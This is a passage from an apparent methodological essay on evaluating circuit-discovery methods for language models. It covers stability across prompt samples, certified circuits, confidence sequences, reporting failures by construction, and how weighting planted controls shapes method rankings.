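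The designer should also commit to an analysis in advance. Mahale published a dated analysis plan before running the main experiment on GPT-2 small, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. Mahale logged later changes and noted whether each one was made before or after seeing the affected result.

### How much results vary by chance

A method's score depends partly on which prompts it is run on. On GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly on each prompt and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. In these cases, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves a standard error of about 5% of the mean for exact patching and at least 10% for EAP. EAP could therefore easily rank two edges in the wrong order if their true average effects differ by 10%.

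Méloux and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues suggest a tentative minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which means that equal-sized circuits would share 89% of their edges.

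These figures justify repeating experiments, but they do not predict how much a method will vary on a planted circuit. Datasets newly drawn from the same source gave a higher overlap (0.790) than resampled datasets did. In theory, two resampled datasets should differ about as much as two new ones of the same size, so this gap needs an explanation. Overlap is also volatile when circuits are small. The circuits in the comparison of seven settings had between 3 and 33 edges, and two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of only 0.56. On the indirect-object task, the circuits in that comparison disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their differences are weak evidence about circuits that work.

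A stable method can also be inaccurate. EAP, for example, can miss the same OR edges every time. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict faithfulness. The designer of a planted control can instead report how much the AUROC varies between prompt samples.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to separate unstable edges from stable ones. They delete each prompt with a fixed probability $p$, run the method on what remains, and repeat this many times. An edge counts as in the circuit if the method includes it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of runs, and as out if the method excludes it that often. Otherwise the procedure gives no answer. With high confidence, a decision stays the same after any $r$ additions, removals or replacements of prompts, where

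$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 5. If the procedure confidently includes an edge outside a planted circuit, that suggests a systematic error, while an edge it gives no answer for may only need more data. At $p = 0.9$, each run uses only about ten of every 100 prompts, so the small samples could explain many missing answers. The guarantee covers only stability, so the procedure can certify a wrong answer.

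The check should vary the method's random seed and the planted network as well as the prompts. Repeating a method with different seeds measures the method's randomness, and retraining the planted network measures how much the result depends on that network. The TopKLoRA experiments, for example, trained every configuration with five seeds. A comparison meant to apply to a type of planted circuit should count each independently built network as one observation, however many prompts or seeds are run on it.

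### Testing while the results come in

Researchers often look at early results and decide whether to continue. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes they fixed the sample size beforehand. If they keep checking and stop when the result looks good, the chance of a false conclusion rises above 5%.

Asiaee replaces ordinary intervals with confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check. For a score between 0 and 1 and a fixed sample size $n$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with half-width

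$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 samples, this is 0.030. To allow unlimited checking, Asiaee divides the permitted error over all possible sample sizes, which widens the half-width to 0.070.

A version based on betting is much narrower when scores vary little. For each candidate value $m$ of the true mean, an imaginary gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets against $m$:

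$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier results. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The procedure therefore rejects any $m$ for which the capital reaches 20. Asiaee tested a 13-head circuit for the indirect-object task. Establishing that the circuit recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour took 102 samples with the betting version and 1,875 with the version based on Hoeffding's inequality.

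Two methods should run on the same samples, because the difference between their scores usually varies less than the scores themselves. In one of Asiaee's paired comparisons, two compressed networks differed by 0.033. The Hoeffding confidence interval had a half-width of 0.067 and included zero, while the betting interval had a half-width of 0.016 and excluded it.

To use this on planted controls, the designer can draw networks at random from a declared set of constructions, run both methods on each, and record the difference in AUROC. The number of networks is then the main limit on precision. With 16 networks, as in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.34 for one method's mean AUROC. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 networks, which is practical for compiled networks but not for networks that take hours to train. Betting-based confidence intervals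 can reduce the number needed, but running more prompts on the same 16 networks cannot replace adding networks.

Testing many combinations also increases the chance of a false result. With four methods and seven constructions, dividing the 5% error among all 28 results widens the half-width at 738 samples from 0.05 to about 0.07. Asiaee also notes that certification makes an estimate reliable but doesn't show that the metric measures the right thing. If the control is biased, adding samples makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

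### Reporting by construction before averaging

Geng and colleagues' results show how an average can mislead. For pairs of a reference circuit and an altered one, they found these misranking rates:

| Task | Faithfulness measured with mean ablation | With zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Greater-than | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Average | 17.8% | 29.8% |

Mean ablation did better on average but much worse on the indirect-object task. Someone who studies that kind of task would make the wrong choice if they relied on the average.

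Excluding failed runs can also skew an average unintentionally. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, divided equally among four evaluation metrics. Under a rule fixed in advance, 52.3% of them produced no circuit. The rule discarded 0.3% of the combinations for one metric and 77.9% for another, so the first metric made up 52% of the remaining results instead of 25%. The same can happen if the designer leaves out runs where mask learning fails to converge on circuits with OR gates. A report should give the number of failures for each method and construction, and show how the ranking changes if each failure counts as a miss.

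Different scores should go in separate columns because they may disagree. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, reports behavioural recovery, component overlap and performance under ablation separately for this reason.

### Whether any control can be neutral

A critic could accept all these steps and still object that no control is neutral, because choosing constructions means choosing weights. In the table of five computations, integrated gradients find OR and miss the sharp threshold, while noising does the opposite. On everything else they agree. If $w$ is the share of the suite that each computation receives, then

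$$\text{noising's share of finds} - \text{integrated gradients' share} = w_{\text{threshold}} - w_{\text{OR}}$$

Noising therefore scores best whenever thresholds outnumber OR gates. Weighting every computation equally is also a choice, and any computation the designer leaves out gets zero weight. The proportions measured in real models depend on the discovery method, so copying them is not a neutral solution either.

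Evidence from input attribution supports the critic. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings of methods differed greatly between models, datasets and evaluation protocols, but were consistent between checkpoints from the same training run. Testing several checkpoints of one planted network would therefore give a false impression of agreement.

The objection is correct, but it does not apply equally to every conclusion. In the same table, integrated gradients find everything the gradient finds and more, so they do at least as well under any weights. The same is true of noising compared with the gradient. Of the six possible pairs of methods, only the other four can change order when the weights change. (These conclusions still depend on the cut-off: at 0.6, the gradient finds AND and integrated gradients do not.)

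When the ranking of two methods depends on the weights, the designer can state the weights used and report where the ranking reverses. A finding such as "noising wins if thresholds outnumber OR gates" is more useful than either method's average, because readers can apply it to the networks they care about. Critics who prefer different weights can also recalculate the result without repeating the experiment.

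This is enough for most uses of a control, such as finding a method's weaknesses, testing whether a new version improves on an old one, or choosing a method for a known type of computation. It is not enough to identify the best method for ordinary language models, because that requires weights nobody has measured independently of the methods. A control can still be neutral in the sense defined earlier, which prevents hidden advantages, but the designer has to choose the weights by judgement and state that choice.
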